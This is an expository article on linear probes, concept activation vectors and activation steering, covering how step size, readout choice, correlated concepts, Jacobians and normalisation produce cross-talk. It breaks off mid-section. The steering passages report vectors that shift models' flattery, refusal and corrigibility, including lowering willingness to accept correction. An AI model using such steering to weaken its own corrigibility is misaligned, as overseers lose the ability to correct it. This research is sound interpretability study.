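# Concept activation vectors and latent steering: what else changes when a representation moves along a probe direction

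## What is a probe direction, and what does it mean to move along it?

A probe direction is a direction in the space of a neural network's internal states along which some quantity, such as the sentiment of a sentence or the mass of a galaxy in a picture, appears to increase. Researchers obtain it from a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts the quantity from the internal state. They can then move the internal state along this direction and observe the effects. The quantity they targeted usually changes, but others often change with it, which limits both what researchers can prove about the network from the experiment and how well they can control the network this way.

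### Representations and linear probes

A neural network turns its input into numbers and transforms them layer by layer. The list of numbers it computes for an input at one layer is the representation of that input, written h. We can picture h as a point in a space with one dimension per number. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one of the four language models that Raj tests in *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), each token (a word or piece of a word) is represented by 4,096 numbers at every layer. A single number seldom means anything by itself. Concepts often line up better with directions, which are fixed mixtures of many numbers. Barez, Wu and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation that holds for some concepts and fails for others in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), their survey of research on the inner workings of networks.

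A linear probe looks for such a direction. The researcher collects representations of many inputs, labels each input with the quantity of interest y, and finds a weight vector w and a constant b for which

ŷ = wᵀh + b

comes close to y. The product wᵀh means: multiply each entry of h by the matching entry of w and add up the results. For a graded quantity the usual method is ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty λ||w||² on the length of the weight vector. For a yes-or-no concept it is logistic regression, often with the same penalty, and ŷ is then the log-odds that the concept is present. The network itself stays frozen throughout. Duraphe, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *What AstroPT knows about galaxies*, for instance, fit ridge probes for luminosity, stellar mass and redshift to the representations of AstroPT, a network that learned from 8.7 million galaxy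 images by reconstructing patches of them.

Without a penalty, a logistic fit may have no finite solution. Labelled examples are often no more numerous than the dimensions of h, so a flat boundary can frequently separate two classes without mistakes. When it does, making w longer always lowers the logistic loss a little further, as Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *RAPTOR*. The penalty also makes the direction more stable. Gao and colleagues refitted their probes twenty times, dropping a random fifth of the examples each time, and compared the resulting directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Ignoring sign, the median similarity was 0.90 when they tuned the penalty on validation data and 0.81 when they fixed it in advance. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) gives a reason more relevant to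 steering, which is that unpenalised probes favour directions that interventions on the network do not confirm.

A good fit shows that the information is present in h, but not that the network uses it. As Barez and colleagues note, a layer can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. A probe for one property may also succeed by detecting another that is correlated with it, as word frequency is with part of speech. Researchers move the representation to test whether the network uses the information, by checking whether anything changes as a result.

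### The move and its size

The probe direction is the weight vector divided by its own length, v = w/||w||, and the move is

h(α) = h + αv,

where α is the step size, positive for more of the concept and negative for less. A toy case with two dimensions shows the arithmetic. If w = (3, 4), its length is 5 and v = (0.6, 0.8). A step of α = 2 takes the representation (1, 2) to (2.2, 3.6), and wᵀh goes from 11 to 21. The change of 10 is the step size times the length of w.

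Scaling to length one removes the effect of w's length, which depends on the label units and the penalty. Multiplying all the labels by ten, as in a change of units, makes w ten times as long (if λ stays the same), and a heavier penalty makes it shorter. Neither should affect how far the representation moves. Once v has length one, α is the distance moved.

The relative size of a step of 10 depends on the typical length of h, which varies widely between models. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports average lengths, at the layers it studies, of about 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model. A step of 10 is under one per cent of the average length in Qwen and more than a quarter of it in Llama. Comparing models in raw units can therefore mislead. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) pushed Qwen3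 language models toward concepts such as Paris with one fixed coefficient in raw units, and the models appeared easier to push the larger they were. But the same coefficient displaced the representation by 12 to 27 per cent of its length, with no clear relation to model size. The raw units, the way the effect was scored, and the fixed layer and strength of the push were three loose choices behind the apparent trend, and correcting any one of them removed it.

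One remedy is to express α as a fraction of the length of h, as Wu and colleagues and *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) do. A step of 0.1 then has the same relative size at every layer and in every model. The fraction has to be small, though. In the vision-language model of *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), the representations at the relevant layers have lengths of roughly 244 to 391, while the average difference between frightening and neutral inputs has a length of only 33 to 59. A step as long as the representation itself would be about seven times as long as that difference.

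The other remedy is to compute vᵀh for many ordinary inputs, take the standard deviation σ of those values (their typical distance from the average), and set α = kσ. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) scaled its steps this way, and *IDEEA* (2026) still scales by a standard deviation. For a probe direction, ŷ equals ||w|| times vᵀh plus a constant, so a step of one σ shifts the prediction by one standard deviation of the probe's own predictions. Scaling by σ also adjusts for differences in spread between models, which are even larger than the differences in length. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found an average variance per dimension, within a class of examples, of about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. The corresponding standard deviations are about 0.1 and roughly 60 to 80.

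Within one model, standard deviations are probably the better unit, because they show whether a step stays within the range that real inputs cover along v. A step within that range can still produce a representation unlike any real one, because it leaves the rest of h unchanged, while in real data the rest of h usually shifts too when the concept changes.

### Where to read the result

After the move, some function, called a readout, has to turn the altered state into a quantity. The choice of readout determines what the experiment tests.

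At the layer where the representation is moved, the probe's reading changes by exactly α||w||, as in the toy case, and keeps rising linearly however large α becomes. Gao and colleagues use this to calculate in advance the smallest step that brings a probe to a chosen probability. The change follows from algebra and would be the same if the network never used the concept, because no part of the network has yet run on the altered representation. Changes in other probes' readings at that layer also follow from algebra, and depend on the angles between those probes' directions and the direction of the move.

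To see how the network responds to the move, one can run the remaining layers on the moved representation and apply a probe at a later layer. In transformers, the design behind most current language models, that probe may respond mainly to the vector αv that the researcher added, even if the layers in between did not use it. This is because each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, rather than replacing what came before, so αv is carried forward to later layers. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) therefore splits the effect on the model's final scores into the part due to the vector carried forward in the residual stream and a remainder.

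The model's output is the most demanding place to look for the effect of a step. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) have a language model rate how happy or sad a story is, from 0 to 10, after each sentence. They average the possible ratings, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns to them. Their linear probes predict these ratings from the representation, and steering the representation for happiness shifts the ratings. The output does not always change in proportion to the size of the step. When Wu and colleagues increased the step, the effect on their models' word probabilities peaked at low to intermediate strengths and then fell, as larger steps began to degrade the output in general.

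An intervention's effect can also look different depending on where it is measured. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truthfulness in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke the representation into many small components, some of which mattered to the probe and some to the model's own answer of true or false. They removed components instead of adding a vector, and each time they recorded both the probe's reading and the model's answer. Removing components that mattered only to the probe shifted its reading by a relative 0.24 and flipped about 6 per cent of the answers. Removing an equal number that mattered to both shifted the reading by only 0.05 but flipped 13 per cent of the answers, so ranking the two interventions by the probe's reading alone would have put them in the wrong order.

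### Target response, cross-talk and clean directions

When someone moves AstroPT's representation of a galaxy along the stellar-mass direction, toward higher mass, the change in decoded mass is the target response. If the probes for luminosity and redshift also give different readings on the moved representation, those differences are cross-talk, which is change in the readout of one concept caused by a move along the direction of another. (Redshift is the stretching of a galaxy's light on its way here, and is greater for more distant galaxies.) Cross-talk can also be measured in a model's output. Raj steers a language model toward one behaviour, such as flattering the user, scores a different one, such as refusing requests, and subtracts the unsteered model's score. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) calls adding the probe vector the standard approach and warns in the same passage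 that it may alter other concepts unintentionally.

Some cross-talk is expected. A more massive galaxy has more stars and therefore gives off more light, so decoded luminosity should rise when mass doubles. Mass and redshift are also correlated in the catalogue, but Duraphe and colleagues attribute this mainly to the survey, because distant galaxies look faint and only the bright, massive ones get into the sample. Making a galaxy more massive does not move it further away. As a working definition, then, a clean direction changes its own concept and leaves unchanged any quantity that does not depend on that concept. By this standard, the mass direction may raise luminosity but should not change redshift.

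Applying this definition requires deciding which quantities depend on which, and the data cannot settle that. Even the link between mass and luminosity is debatable, because two equally bright galaxies can differ in mass if one has older, dimmer stars. A researcher who wants to vary mass at fixed brightness is setting a stricter test and should say so beforehand. Artificial data can avoid this problem. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) generates sentences from a grammar with labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area that do not depend on one another, so a clean direction for one should leave the other three unchanged. In every case, a direction is clean only for the quantities researchers measured, at the readout they chose and over the range of steps they tried.

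Correlation in the training data makes clean directions hard to find. Covariance is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their averages, so it measures whether they tend to lie above or below those averages together. Correlation is covariance divided by both standard deviations, which puts it between −1 and 1 whatever the units. A probe can use anything that helps predict the label. If the more distant galaxies in the sample are also more massive, anything in the representation that tracks distance helps predict mass and can receive weight in w. Moving along v then changes that part of the representation too. Sadeghi and Becker point out more generally that a direction may predict a concept well by using correlated variation without being the best direction for changing the model.

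The severity of this problem depends on how strongly the concepts are correlated. Mueller and colleagues controlled the correlation in artificial sentences and found that their probes identified the concepts about equally well until the correlation between two of them passed 0.5, when performance began to decline. If two concepts are perfectly correlated, no method can tell them apart without further assumptions, but in principle a few examples that break the correlation are enough to distinguish them.

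The target response does not show whether an edit has also changed other features. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes a test of a learned editing method that is more elaborate than adding a vector. In the test, the concept became increasingly entangled with features that the edit was supposed to preserve. A classifier recognised the concept's new value every time, at every level of entanglement, but the error in the edited result rose from 0.011 to 0.206, measured against the correct answer with those features held fixed.

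## How does this compare with concept activation vectors and activation steering?

Concept activation vectors and activation steering are closely related to moving a representation along a probe direction. Researchers who study image classifiers use concept activation vectors to test whether a network's decisions are sensitive to a concept that people can name. Researchers who work on language models use activation steering to change what a model writes. The directions are much the same in all three methods, but the methods differ in how far they move the representation and in what they measure afterwards. Researchers using either of the other two methods can therefore miss cross-talk that a set of probes would detect.

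### Testing with concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the concept activation vector (CAV) and a test based on it, TCAV. A typical use is to find out whether an image classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras. The user collects photos of striped things and a set of random photos, and records each photo's representation at one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets. The CAV is the unit vector at right angles to the classifier's flat boundary, pointing towards the striped examples. The concept does not have to be one of the network's own classes, and a few examples can be enough. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from a search engine to study the class "dumbbell".

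If the linear classifier is a logistic regression, the CAV is a probe direction v. Other ways of computing the CAV are also common. According to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), the original software defaults to a linear support vector machine, which fits the boundary with the widest margin between the two sets, and some later methods use the difference between the two average representations.

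The next step measures how the network's output depends on this direction. Write g(h) for the score that the network gives to the class "zebra", before it converts scores into probabilities, as a function of the representation h. The sensitivity of that score to the concept is

S(h) = lim (ε → 0) [g(h + εv) − g(h)] / ε = ∇g(h) · v

S is the change in the class score divided by the step size ε, in the limit as ε approaches zero. Researchers can compute S without taking a step, because standard software computes the gradient ∇g, which lists the slope of the score along each dimension of h. The dot product of ∇g and v is S, the slope along the concept direction.

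The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which S is positive. If 80 out of 100 zebra photos have a positive slope along the stripes direction, the score is 0.8. This makes scores easy to compare between classes, but a tiny slope counts as much as a steep one. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a variant that takes the size of the slope into account by averaging S over the images that the network assigns to the class.

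Even two random sets of images produce a CAV, so the score needs a significance test. Kim and colleagues retrain the CAV, typically 500 times, with a new set of random images each time, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. In the image classifier GoogLeNet, this test eliminated CAVs for "dotted" that had given high scores for zebras at one layer. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) instead compare the scores with those of random CAVs. They train 30 CAVs per concept, using the same concept examples but different random images each time, and another group of CAVs that each separate two random sets. A concept passes if the two average scores differ at p < 0.01. The average for random CAVs is usually close to 0.5, since a random direction is about as likely to lower a class score as to raise it.

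Passing such a test is a fairly weak result. With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.1 across them, an average score of 0.52 would pass easily. The runs also share their concept examples, so the test does not measure how much the score would change with different photos of stripes. *ICON decomposition* (2026) notes that small changes to the examples can shift scores substantially. The test also cannot separate a concept from its correlates, because every retraining on the same striped photos can pick up the same correlations.

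TCAV did well in an experiment where Kim and colleagues roughly knew the right answer. They trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in pictures with a caption written on them, and varied how often the caption was wrong. To find out how much each network relied on the picture itself, they tested it on pictures without captions. The TCAV scores for the picture and for the caption closely matched the results. This was a favourable case, though, because they could make examples of captions with the rest of the picture scrambled, and few real concepts can be isolated like that.

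### The slope and the walk

A researcher can also walk the representation along v, moving it in a series of steps and taking a reading after each one to produce a response curve. TCAV measures the slope S of the class-score curve at its starting point. If the curve is a straight line, the slope is enough to predict how the score will change, because a step of α changes it by αS. If the curve bends, the score can end the walk lower even though the initial slope was positive, or higher even though it was negative.

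Suppose the zebra score depends on the amount of stripe, t = vᵀh, as g = 4t − t². It rises until t = 2 and then falls, perhaps because very dense stripes look more like a deckchair than a zebra. The slope is 4 − 2t. Of ten zebra photos, eight have t = 1.5 and a slope of +1, and two have t = 3 and a slope of −2. The TCAV score is therefore 0.8, and the average slope is also positive, at 0.4. A walk gives these changes in the zebra score:

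| Step size α | Each of the eight photos | Each of the two photos | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.09 | −0.21 | +0.03 |
| 0.5 | +0.25 | −1.25 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | −0.6 |
| 2 | −2 | −8 | −3.2 |

A small step in the stripe direction raises the score for most of the photos, consistent with the TCAV score of 0.8, but a step of 2 lowers it for all of them.

TCAV can also miss a change in the score that a walk would produce. Many networks contain units that output zero until their input passes a threshold. Below the threshold the slope is zero, so TCAV does not count the image as positive, but a walk that crosses the threshold will change the score.

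For moderate steps, the change in the score is approximately

αS + ½α²κ

where κ, the second derivative along v, measures how sharply the curve bends at the start. In the zebra example κ is −2 and the formula is exact. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, study this second term for vectors that steer language models. They look for the directions in which the response bends most sharply. These make up only 1 to 5 per cent of a typical steering vector's squared length, but steering along them alone pushed the behaviour the wrong way at rates of 53 to 100 per cent, depending on the condition. Removing them barely changed the vector (the cosine similarity with the original stayed above 0.974) and typically reduced the bend by a factor of four. Two directions that look almost identical can thus have quite different response curves.

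If the rest of the network after the chosen layer is linear, moving along v adds no information beyond the slope, because the class score changes linearly, with the same slope for every image. Each CAV then has a TCAV score of exactly 0 or 1, and Nicolson and colleagues leave such layers out.

*Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) keeps the class score as the readout but moves the representation in finite steps along a logistic-regression CAV and measures how the score changes. This solves the problem of the bend but does not measure cross-talk. The zebra score may rise because the move added stripes or because it also added grass, and only a readout for grass can distinguish the two.

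### Layers, correlated concepts and position

Nicolson and colleagues examined three reasons why a CAV may not represent the concept it is labelled with. These reasons also matter for probe directions, since researchers obtain both in the same way. Some of the evidence comes from Elements, an artificial image dataset in which the experimenters decide which colours, shapes and textures occur together. Most of the rest comes from ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with ImageNet photos.

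CAVs for the same concept at two layers are not interchangeable. Nicolson and colleagues call two CAVs consistent if, for every input, adding one at the earlier layer changes the later layer's activations in the same way as adding the other there directly. They prove that this requires the computation between the layers to be linear, apart from a possible periodic part, and in practice it is not. In ResNet-50, they moved the representation along a stripes CAV by about one per cent of its average length. Even a vector optimised to reproduce the effect at the later layer could not do so exactly. The ordinary stripes CAV at that layer did worse than the optimised vector but better than CAVs from random images.

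As a result, TCAV scores can depend on the layer. Nicolson and colleagues measured agreement on a scale from 0, where half the layers suggest a positive influence and half a negative one, to 1, where all layers agree. Layers usually agreed, with an average of 0.841 over 690 pairs of a concept and a class in Elements and 0.868 over 96 pairs in ResNet-50. But 23 per cent of the pairs in Elements and 14 per cent in ResNet-50 scored 0.5 or less. With eight layers, a score of 0.5 means a split of six to two. In one case the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although linear classifiers recognised shapes with more than 93 per cent accuracy at both. High probe accuracy therefore does not prevent this problem. *GCAV* (2025) reports similar variation in GoogLeNet and proposes a method that makes scores more consistent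 across layers, which makes them easier to use but not necessarily correct.

Correlated concepts are a more serious problem, because they can produce a high score for a concept the network does not use. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of the Elements dataset. When all combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally likely, the similarity between the CAVs for red and triangle was not positive. When only triangles could be red, it was slightly positive. When red and triangle always occurred together, the two CAVs were almost as similar as repeated CAVs for a single concept.

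They then computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", which has nothing to do with colour. In the network trained on all combinations, only stripes and triangle had high scores across several layers. In the network whose only red training shapes were triangles, red also had a high score. Yet this network probably did not rely on red, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images containing striped triangles, including green and blue ones. The red CAV had a high score because it pointed partly towards "triangle", so moving a representation along it would also raise the triangle reading.

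Some overlap between CAVs is legitimate under the earlier definition of a clean direction, because some concepts do depend on each other. In Elements, a shape has only one colour, so a red shape can't also be blue or green. CAVs for different colours had negative similarity, so moving towards red also means moving away from blue and green.

A CAV also depends on its negative examples. Kim and colleagues observed that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have CAVs far from right angles. They proposed relative CAVs, which separate a concept from related concepts instead of from random images. A relative CAV for stripes might use dotted and meshed textures as its negative set. Nicolson and colleagues found an unwanted effect of related negatives in a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. With random images as negatives, the CAVs for medical concepts were only 50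 to 65 per cent accurate. Using images in which a doctor had marked the feature as absent raised accuracy to between 60 and 75 per cent, but concepts with opposite meanings then often had the most similar CAVs. The CAV for "regular vascular structures" had a positive similarity with only one other, "irregular vascular structures". They suspect that this is because the two shared a negative set, in which case both CAVs may mostly have represented the presence of any vascular structures. They concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could support meaningful scores.

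A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears in the example images. In a convolutional network, each entry of the CAV corresponds to a position in a grid over the image, so one can see which parts of the image contribute most. When the examples showed stripes only on the left, the CAV was concentrated on the left. For the class "striped triangles on the left", CAVs trained on left-hand stripes had high scores, while those trained on right-hand stripes often did not differ significantly from random CAVs. Such CAVs can help check whether a network treats all positions alike. But even when the examples had no positional bias, individual CAVs had uneven patterns that disappeared only in the average over many training runs. A walk along a single probe direction lacks that averaging, so it may be wise to repeat the walk with several retrained probes.

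### Steering a language model

Activation steering moves a representation far enough along a direction to change what the model writes. The main methods differ in how they obtain the vector and at which tokens they add it.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, need only two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They pad the prompts to the same number of tokens, run the model on each, and subtract one prompt's representations at a chosen layer from the other's. This gives a short sequence of vectors, one per token position. They multiply these vectors by a coefficient, add them to the representations of the user's prompt at the same layer, starting from the first token, and let the model continue as usual.

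Their checks mostly concern the output. With a "weddings" vector at the best layer, GPT-2-XL mentioned weddings in more than 90 per cent of its continuations, up from about 2 per cent. They also checked for side effects with a general-knowledge test of 29,774 sentences, and the vector made almost no difference. Steering reduced fluency in other experiments. When they steered OPT to continue negative film reviews positively, the success rate rose from 0.445 to 0.564, but a measure of disfluency more than doubled, from 9.4 to 21.

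Two prompts chosen to differ in the target also differ in unrelated ways. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) reduce this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question with two different answer letters, one of which matches the target behaviour, such as flattering the user. They subtract the representations at the answer letter, average the differences, and add the resulting vector at every token after the user's prompt. This mean-difference direction generally differs from a probe's weight vector, which also depends on how the representations spread around their averages.

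Panickssery and colleagues judge success by the probability the model gives to the matching answer on 50 new questions and by GPT-4's ratings of free-form answers. For corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, the average probability in Llama 2 13B was 0.45 with the vector subtracted, 0.57 without it and 0.83 with it added. For flattery the three values were 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so adding and subtracting the vector both lowered the probability. The response may bend, as in the zebra example, though with 50 questions a drop of 0.03 could easily be noise. In the smaller 7B model, GPT-4's ratings of flattery rose at each step from subtracting the vector to adding it.

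They checked for side effects with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The average probability of the correct answer was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it, which they do not consider a significant effect. Still, subtracting the vector lowered this probability by 0.02 to 0.06 for six of the seven behaviours. More importantly, a knowledge test can show that steering has damaged the model, but it is not designed to show whether a vector for flattery also changes how often the model refuses requests.

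*Inference-Time Intervention* uses probes to choose where to intervene and a difference in averages to set the direction. It starts from questions with answers labelled true or false, and works on attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. As Panickssery and colleagues describe it, the method uses linear probes for truthfulness to choose a small number of heads, then shifts their activations at every token along the direction from the average for false answers to the average for true ones.

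More recent work often uses a simpler method. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), the vector is the average representation of responses labelled "derail" minus the average of the others, scaled to length one. The experimenters add α times this vector at layer 40, about halfway through the network, at every token. They use half of their 100 items to compute the vector and the other half to test it. The model always picks its most probable next token, which removes randomness, and a run with α = 0 controls for differences in software. This procedure is close to a walk, except that the readout is an automated judge's classification of the text. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* points out that α still tends to be chosen by trial and error.

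The same approach works for images. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) steered a model that answers questions about pictures, adding the vector only at the image tokens. Another language model rated the answers for coherence and for how far they had moved towards the target. Steering a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza" made the model describe a picnic, which kept the outdoor setting. This example is relevant to cross-talk but does not measure it.

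Averages can also hide inputs that respond in the wrong direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared 36 datasets and found that steering worked better when the differences for individual pairs pointed in similar directions. When they did not, more inputs moved the opposite way. TCAV has an advantage here because its score is the share of inputs with a positive slope, so a score of 0.8 means the slope is not positive for a fifth of them. Steering studies could similarly report the share of inputs that move in the intended direction at the step size they use.

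Some steering studies use linear classifiers to measure the result. *Curveball Steering* (2026) applies them at the last layer, over a range of strengths, but to detect the behaviour that the experimenters are steering towards. A walk that measures cross-talk also needs probes for other concepts. The table compares the usual forms of the three methods.

| | TCAV | Walk read by probes | Activation steering |
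|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the direction | Normal of a linear classifier, usually concept examples against random ones | Weight vector of a linear probe | Usually a difference between average representations |
| Size of the move | Infinitely small | A range of finite steps | One or a few finite steps, set by trial and error |
| Readout | The network's score for a class | Probes for several quantities, at the same layer or a later one | The model's text or answer probabilities |
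| What a positive result shows | A slight move raises the class score for more inputs than a random direction would | The readings change over the range tested; at the same layer this follows from algebra alone | Adding the vector shifts the output towards the target |
| Are other concepts normally measured? | No, only the class score | Yes, if there are probes for them | Seldom; fluency and general knowledge are more usual |

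## Why do other readouts change when a representation moves along one direction?

Moving a representation along one probe direction usually changes the readings of several probes at once. At the layer where the move happens, these changes depend only on the angles between the probe directions. At later layers, they also depend on what the network computes, how it rescales its representations, and the size of the step.

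### At the same layer

Take a probe j with weights w_j and constant b_j. Its reading is w_jᵀh + b_j before the move and w_jᵀ(h + αv_A) + b_j after a step α along the direction for concept A. Subtracting one from the other gives

change in readout j = α w_jᵀv_A = α||w_j|| cos(w_j, w_A)

where cos is the cosine similarity of the two weight vectors. The representation h has dropped out, so the change is the same for every input. If j is A itself, the cosine is 1 and the formula gives the familiar change of α||w_A||, which is arithmetic and not evidence. The same is true of the other probes: a researcher can fill in the whole cross-effect matrix for this layer from the weight vectors, without moving a single representation.

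Suppose w_A = (3, 0) and w_B = (1.2, 1.6). Their lengths are 3 and 2, the unit directions are v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0.6, 0.8), and the cosine between them is 0.6. A step of α = 2 has these effects:

| Move | Change in readout A | Change in readout B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 along A | 6 | 2.4 |
| 2 along B | 3.6 | 4 |

Moving along A changes B by 2.4, but moving along B changes A by 3.6, although the angle between the directions is the same. The changes differ because the probes' weight vectors have different lengths, which multiply everything in column A by 3 and everything in column B by 2. Dividing each column by its probe's length gives 2 and 1.2 in the top row and 1.2 and 2 in the bottom row. The table is now symmetric, but it contains only the cosines multiplied by α.

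Dividing each change by the standard deviation of that readout over ordinary inputs gives a more informative common scale, because it shows how large the cross-talk is compared with natural variation. The table may then be asymmetric again, now because representations really do vary more along some directions than others. Suppose ordinary representations have a standard deviation of 1 along v_A and 0.5 along v_B. A step of one standard deviation along A changes B by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 standard deviations, more than it changes A. A step of one standard deviation along B changes A by only 0.3 standard deviations.

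The same scale works for readouts taken from a model's output. Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026), in *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*, apply it to a network that generates motorway manoeuvres from ten internal numbers. They change one number at a time instead of moving along a probe direction. Raising one number by 0.2 shifts a vehicle's final sideways position by 0.11 standard deviations, and its initial sideways position, starting speed and final speed by 0.04 each. They count changes below 0.1 as practically insignificant, but 0.04 is more than a third of the target response of 0.11, and a larger step could push these changes above 0.1.

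How large a cosine must be before two directions count as overlapping depends on the baseline. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions have cosines with a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.1 is large by that baseline. But real representations do not fill the space evenly. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers of a language model add to the residual stream and found a typical cosine of about −0.2. This is about 13 standard deviations from zero for random directions, but only about 3 for vectors drawn independently from the layers' actual outputs. The baseline for probe directions should likewise come from the model's own data.

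The cosines also vary between layers. *ORBIT* (2026) reports that the steering vectors for two attributes can be nearly orthogonal at one layer and strongly opposed at another. Choosing a different layer therefore changes the pattern of cross-talk but does not necessarily reduce the amount.

### At a later layer

Let F be everything the network computes between the layer of the move and a later layer. For a small step,

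F(h + αv_A) ≈ F(h) + αJv_A

where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of derivatives between the two layers. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the later representation changes with one number in the earlier representation. A probe with weights r_j at the later layer therefore changes by approximately

α r_jᵀJv_A

This differs from the same-layer formula because J can turn, stretch or shrink the step before it reaches the later probe. Grouping the terms as α(Jᵀr_j)ᵀv_A shows that cross-talk depends on the angle between v_A and Jᵀr_j, which is the later readout mapped back to the earlier layer. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, uses the same operation to find directions in earlier layers that correspond to particular output words. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) sets out the mathematics.

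A small example shows how directions at right angles can interact. Imagine a language model that represents "this request is harmful" in the first of two numbers and "I should refuse" in the second. The layers in between keep both numbers and add half of the first to the second:

J = [1, 0; 0.5, 1]

with the semicolon separating the rows. The two concepts have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) at both layers, so at the layer of the move neither affects the other's readout. At the later layer, a step of 2 along the harm direction becomes (2, 1), which raises the refusal readout by 1. A step of 2 along the refusal direction becomes (0, 2), which leaves the harm readout unchanged. The effect runs one way because r_BᵀJv_A and r_AᵀJv_B pick out different entries of J, and nothing forces these to be equal. Raj accordingly separates the cosine between the directions for two behaviours from the measured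 effect of steering one on the other.

Overlap at the layer of the move can also disappear later, because later layers can cancel part of the step. In a transformer, J is the identity matrix, which represents the step carried forward in the residual stream, plus a matrix K, which represents what the layers in between add in response. If K were zero, the later formula would reduce to α r_jᵀv_A, which again depends on the angle between r_j and v_A.

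Patrawala and colleagues show that K is often far from zero. In five of the seven model families they studied, a layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. To find out which parts, they computed the matrix of derivatives of a layer's response in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged it with its transpose, and looked for directions that the resulting matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses. A factor of −1 means that the layer cancels a small step along that direction, 0 means that it leaves the step unchanged, and 0.5 means that it makes the step 50 per cent larger. Where one layer was correcting another, they examined the fifty directions that contributed most to the earlier layer's output, which together accounted for a little over 15 per cent of its variance. The factors for these directions clustered around −1 and 0.5.

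These were the directions of ordinary layer outputs, not of named concepts, so the results do not show how often a layer cancels a probe direction. Averaging the matrix with its transpose also replaces the effect of A on B and the effect of B on A with their mean, so the analysis can measure how much of a step survives but cannot detect one-way effects like the one in the harm and refusal example.

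A probe can read a concept accurately at a layer where steering has no effect on the output. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained a logistic-regression probe that was more than 93 per cent accurate at every layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B, but adding a mean-difference vector at early layers left the probability of the target word unchanged. Steering worked when the vector, passed directly through the model's output weights, favoured the target word. In a test with odd and even numbers, the word "odd" ranked 13,440th by this measure, and steering raised its probability by only 0.003. In the formula, r_jᵀJv_A was close to zero for the readout of interest. Billa's method treats J as the identity, which is more accurate near the output than in early layers.

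J also depends on the input, so averaging it over many inputs gives the correct average response but hides how the response varies between them. For example, if a step raises the readout for B by 1 on half the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average effect is zero even though every input has cross-talk. Ostrow and colleagues measure this variation by dividing the length of the average response by the typical length of the separate responses. The ratio is 1 if the response is the same in every context and 0 if the responses cancel. One context they mention that changes the response is a prompt announcing that today is opposite day. Instead of computing J, one can fit a map to the measured effects of many moves, but a single map for all inputs also hides this variation.

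### Normalisation

Transformer layers usually normalise a representation before using it, which means they rescale it to a standard size. The simplest version divides h by its length. Common versions also apply fixed weights or subtract the average entry, but only the division matters here.

Suppose h = (0, 4), which normalisation turns into (0, 1). A step of 3 along the first axis moves h to (3, 4), which has length 5, so the normalised representation becomes (0.6, 0.8). The second readout falls from 1 to 0.8 even though the step did not change the second entry of h. It is multiplied by 4/5, the ratio of the old length to the new one, as is any other readout at right angles to the step. If many unrelated readouts shrink by the same proportion, normalisation is a likely cause.

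The Jacobian formula gives zero for this change because the slope of the second readout along the first axis is zero at (0, 4). For small steps, the readout falls roughly with the square of the step, so a step of 0.3 lowers it only from 1 to 0.997. If h already points partly along the direction of the move, the slope is not zero, and the sign of the step determines whether the readout rises or falls. Starting from (3, 4), a step of 1 along the first axis lowers the second normalised readout from 0.80 to 0.71, while a step of −1 raises it to 0.89.

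Normalisation discards the length of h, so it would also discard any concept that the network stored there. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested whether networks store concepts in the length. They used seven language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets, one on truthfulness, one on toxicity and two on the sentiment of reviews. For each model and dataset, they trained one linear probe on the raw representation h, one on h divided by its length, and one on the length alone.

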